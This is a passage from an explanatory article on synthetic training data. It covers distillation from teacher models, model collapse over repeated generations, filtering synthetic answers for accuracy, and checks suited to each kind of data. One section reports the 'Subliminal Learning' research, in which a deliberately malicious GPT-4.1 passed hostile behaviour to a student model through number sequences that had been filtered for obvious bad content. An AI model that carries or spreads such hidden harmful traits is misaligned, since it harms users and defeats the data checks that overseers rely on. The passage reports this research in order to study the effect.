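$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is the usual loss on the next token in the text, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}}$ measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two losses. The table shows how much more accurate the student was on 15 benchmarks than the same student trained without a teacher, using the best $\alpha$ for each student-teacher pair.

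| Teacher's training tokens | 0.7B teacher | 1.7B teacher | 3.8B teacher | 8B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 1.3% | 1.4% | 2.6% | 4.3% |
| 100 billion | 0.7% | 1.9% | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| 300 billion | 1.5% | 4.3% | 3.5% | 2.8% |

After little training, the largest teacher was the most useful. After training on 300 billion tokens, it was a better model but less useful than a teacher of the student's own size. Lu and Liu conclude that a large teacher can become too different from a small student to teach it well. Even a teacher that was smaller and less trained than the student helped a little, as long as it had a low weight in the loss.

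These are relative improvements on a baseline of about 40% accuracy, so the difference between 4.3% and 2.8% is roughly 0.6 percentage points. The researchers also tried six values of $\alpha$ for each pair and reported the best, which makes small gains look more reliable than they are. The decline at the top is more convincing because it also appears when they measure how well the student predicts text from other sources.

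The student models in this experiment learned from probabilities, not generated text, and none of the 15 benchmarks is a closed-book trivia test. The results therefore don't show that a weaker GPT model would have made a better teacher for an imitation model. The nearest evidence for generated text comes from BeyondWeb, a 2025 study. According to *It's All Training*, BeyondWeb found that rewriting web pages with a model larger than about 3 billion parameters brought diminishing returns for a given amount of computation. The web page already supplies the facts, so the rewriting model may not need to have learned many of them.

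### Model collapse

A successor model may learn from a predecessor that was trained on model-written text. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) studied this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned a small model, OPT-125M, on Wikipedia text, had it write a new dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits. They called this degeneration "model collapse".

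Rare facts disappear first because each model learns from a limited sample of the previous model's output. If a fact is expected to appear $m$ times in a dataset, the chance that it never appears is about $e^{-m}$. If it is missing, the next model can't learn it from that dataset. In the invented example below, every dataset is the same size and each model repeats a fact, on average, as often as it appeared in the model's training data.

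| Average mentions in the first synthetic dataset | Chance of loss after one generation | Chance of loss after three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | under 0.01% | 1% |
| 1 | 37% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 95% |

Chance alone does this damage. Real models can make it worse by favouring probable wording, which tends to describe familiar things.

Tone is not at risk of being lost in the same way, because nearly every answer contains it. Suppose, as another invented example, that each generation keeps 80% of its predecessor's facts and all of its tone. After three generations, $0.8^3=0.512$, so about 51% of the facts remain, but the model sounds as confident as the original. It may also answer questions about the lost facts with guesses, which the next generation then trains on.

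Human text can stop this decline. If it restores half of whatever is missing in each generation, 84% of the facts remain after three generations, and the share never falls below 83%. Shumailov and colleagues saw much less degradation when they kept 10% of the original text in each round. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, worked out a simple case mathematically. If each generation's data replaces the last, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations $n$. If the data accumulates, the error grows in proportion to

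$$1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{n^2}$$

which never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64.

Later theoretical papers seem to disagree about how much human text is enough. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that collapse is unavoidable when synthetic data fully replaces real data, but may be avoidable if even 1% of the data is real. *Context Collapse* (2026), a review, cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. Both results can hold, because an error can stay within a limit and still stop shrinking as the developer adds data. A little human text might therefore prevent collapse without making the synthetic text harmless.

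Most developers train on synthetic data for one round at a time and keep their human text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested a single round at larger scale and found that the benefits of mixing the right kind of synthetic data with natural text could outweigh the narrower range of wording. Textbook-style synthetic data, however, showed patterns typical of model collapse. The paper also points out that the original theory of collapse used very simple models and that its language experiments only fine-tuned a model for one task.

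The risk may be greater in repeated fine-tuning, where datasets are smaller. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) warns that small changes can add up over several rounds until a model loses its less common skills. Average scores might not show this loss for some time. For example, a model could keep answering factual questions about capital cities while losing the ability to answer questions about minor poets.

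### Which answers a developer can check

To remove wrong answers before training, a developer needs a way to recognise them. This is fairly easy for code, which can be tested, as Abdin and colleagues did with phi-4's synthetic code. The final answer to a maths problem can often be compared with a known result. However, tests can miss a bug, and a faulty argument can reach the right number.

Each claim in a biography has to be checked separately against a source, which may not exist for an obscure person or may disagree with another source. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of a teacher model's outputs are right. If code tests accept all the right programs and 5% of the wrong ones, the resulting dataset is 98% right. If a fact-checker accepts all the true claims and 40% of the false ones, the dataset is only 85% right.

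When phi-4's developers had no known answer to a question, they asked a model the question several times and kept the most common reply. They also dropped questions on which the replies all agreed or were completely inconsistent. Voting works if mistakes are scattered, as they often are in arithmetic, where different slips give different numbers. But if the model has learned something false, such as that Dar es Salaam is the capital of Tanzania, it will give that answer nearly every time and the vote will select it.

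Developers who generate training data from documents can check claims against those documents, but the documents' mistakes also carry over. Abdin and colleagues found that even minor errors in their human-written sources could badly damage the synthetic text. A rewriting model can also add claims that its source doesn't contain, a weakness that *It's All Training* attributes to an earlier method called EntiGraph. Even when a claim passes every check, a particular student model may not know it, so the developer may need to edit the answer to fit that student.

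### Traits that pass through filtered text

Text can also pass on traits that no reader would find in it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) used a system prompt to tell GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls, then had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered the output so that only numbers remained and fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the fine-tuned copy named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

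The researchers got a more serious result with a version of GPT-4.1 that they had made malicious by fine-tuning it on insecure code. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output, but a student model trained on the rest still gave harmful or hostile answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions. Students trained on the unaltered GPT-4.1's output did so less than 1% of the time.

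A simplified version of their proof shows why this can happen. Let the student have parameters $\theta_0$ and the teacher $\theta_0+\delta$, where $\delta$ is small and includes the love of owls. On any set of prompts, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\delta$, where $J$ describes how the outputs respond to each parameter. One training step to reduce the squared difference changes the student's parameters by an amount proportional to $J^{\top}J\delta$. The overlap between this change and $\delta$ is

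$$\delta^{\top}J^{\top}J\,\delta=\lVert J\delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

so the step can't move the student away from the teacher, and it usually moves it closer, whatever the prompts are about.

The argument depends on both models starting from the same parameters. In the experiments, traits did not pass between GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5, which have different base models, so the effect probably did not reach the Berkeley group's LLaMA students of ChatGPT. It matters more to a company that trains one version of a model on text from another version with the same base. The traits in the study were simple and the number tasks artificial, and the researchers did not test whether a habit of confident guessing passes on this way. If it does, deleting the teacher's visible guesses might not be enough to stop it.

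### What to check

The origin of a dataset also matters legally. *EngGPT2* (2026) notes that its developers used NVIDIA data written partly by Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, whose licences then apply to any released model trained on the data. Which accuracy checks are useful depends on the kind of text.

| Kind of synthetic text | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Run each program against tests | Try problems published after the data was collected |
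| Maths solutions | Compare final answers with known results, or use a vote where there are none | Try recent contests |
| Rewritten documents | Check the source, then compare each claim with it | Ask about subjects inside and outside the collection |
| Open-ended factual answers | Look up a sample of claims and test whether the student knows them | Count right, wrong and declined answers separately |
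| Recent web pages of unknown origin | Record where each page came from and keep an archive of older human text | Compare recall of rare facts with the previous generation |
| Text from a model with the same base | Test the teacher itself for unwanted traits | Repeat those tests on the student |

Tests of rare facts need many questions because small models answer so few correctly. If two generations both have a true accuracy of about 5%, chance alone can produce a difference of nearly 2 points on 1,000 questions. On SimpleQA's full set of 4,326 questions, that figure drops to about 0.9 points, so a fall from 6% to 4% would be detectable.
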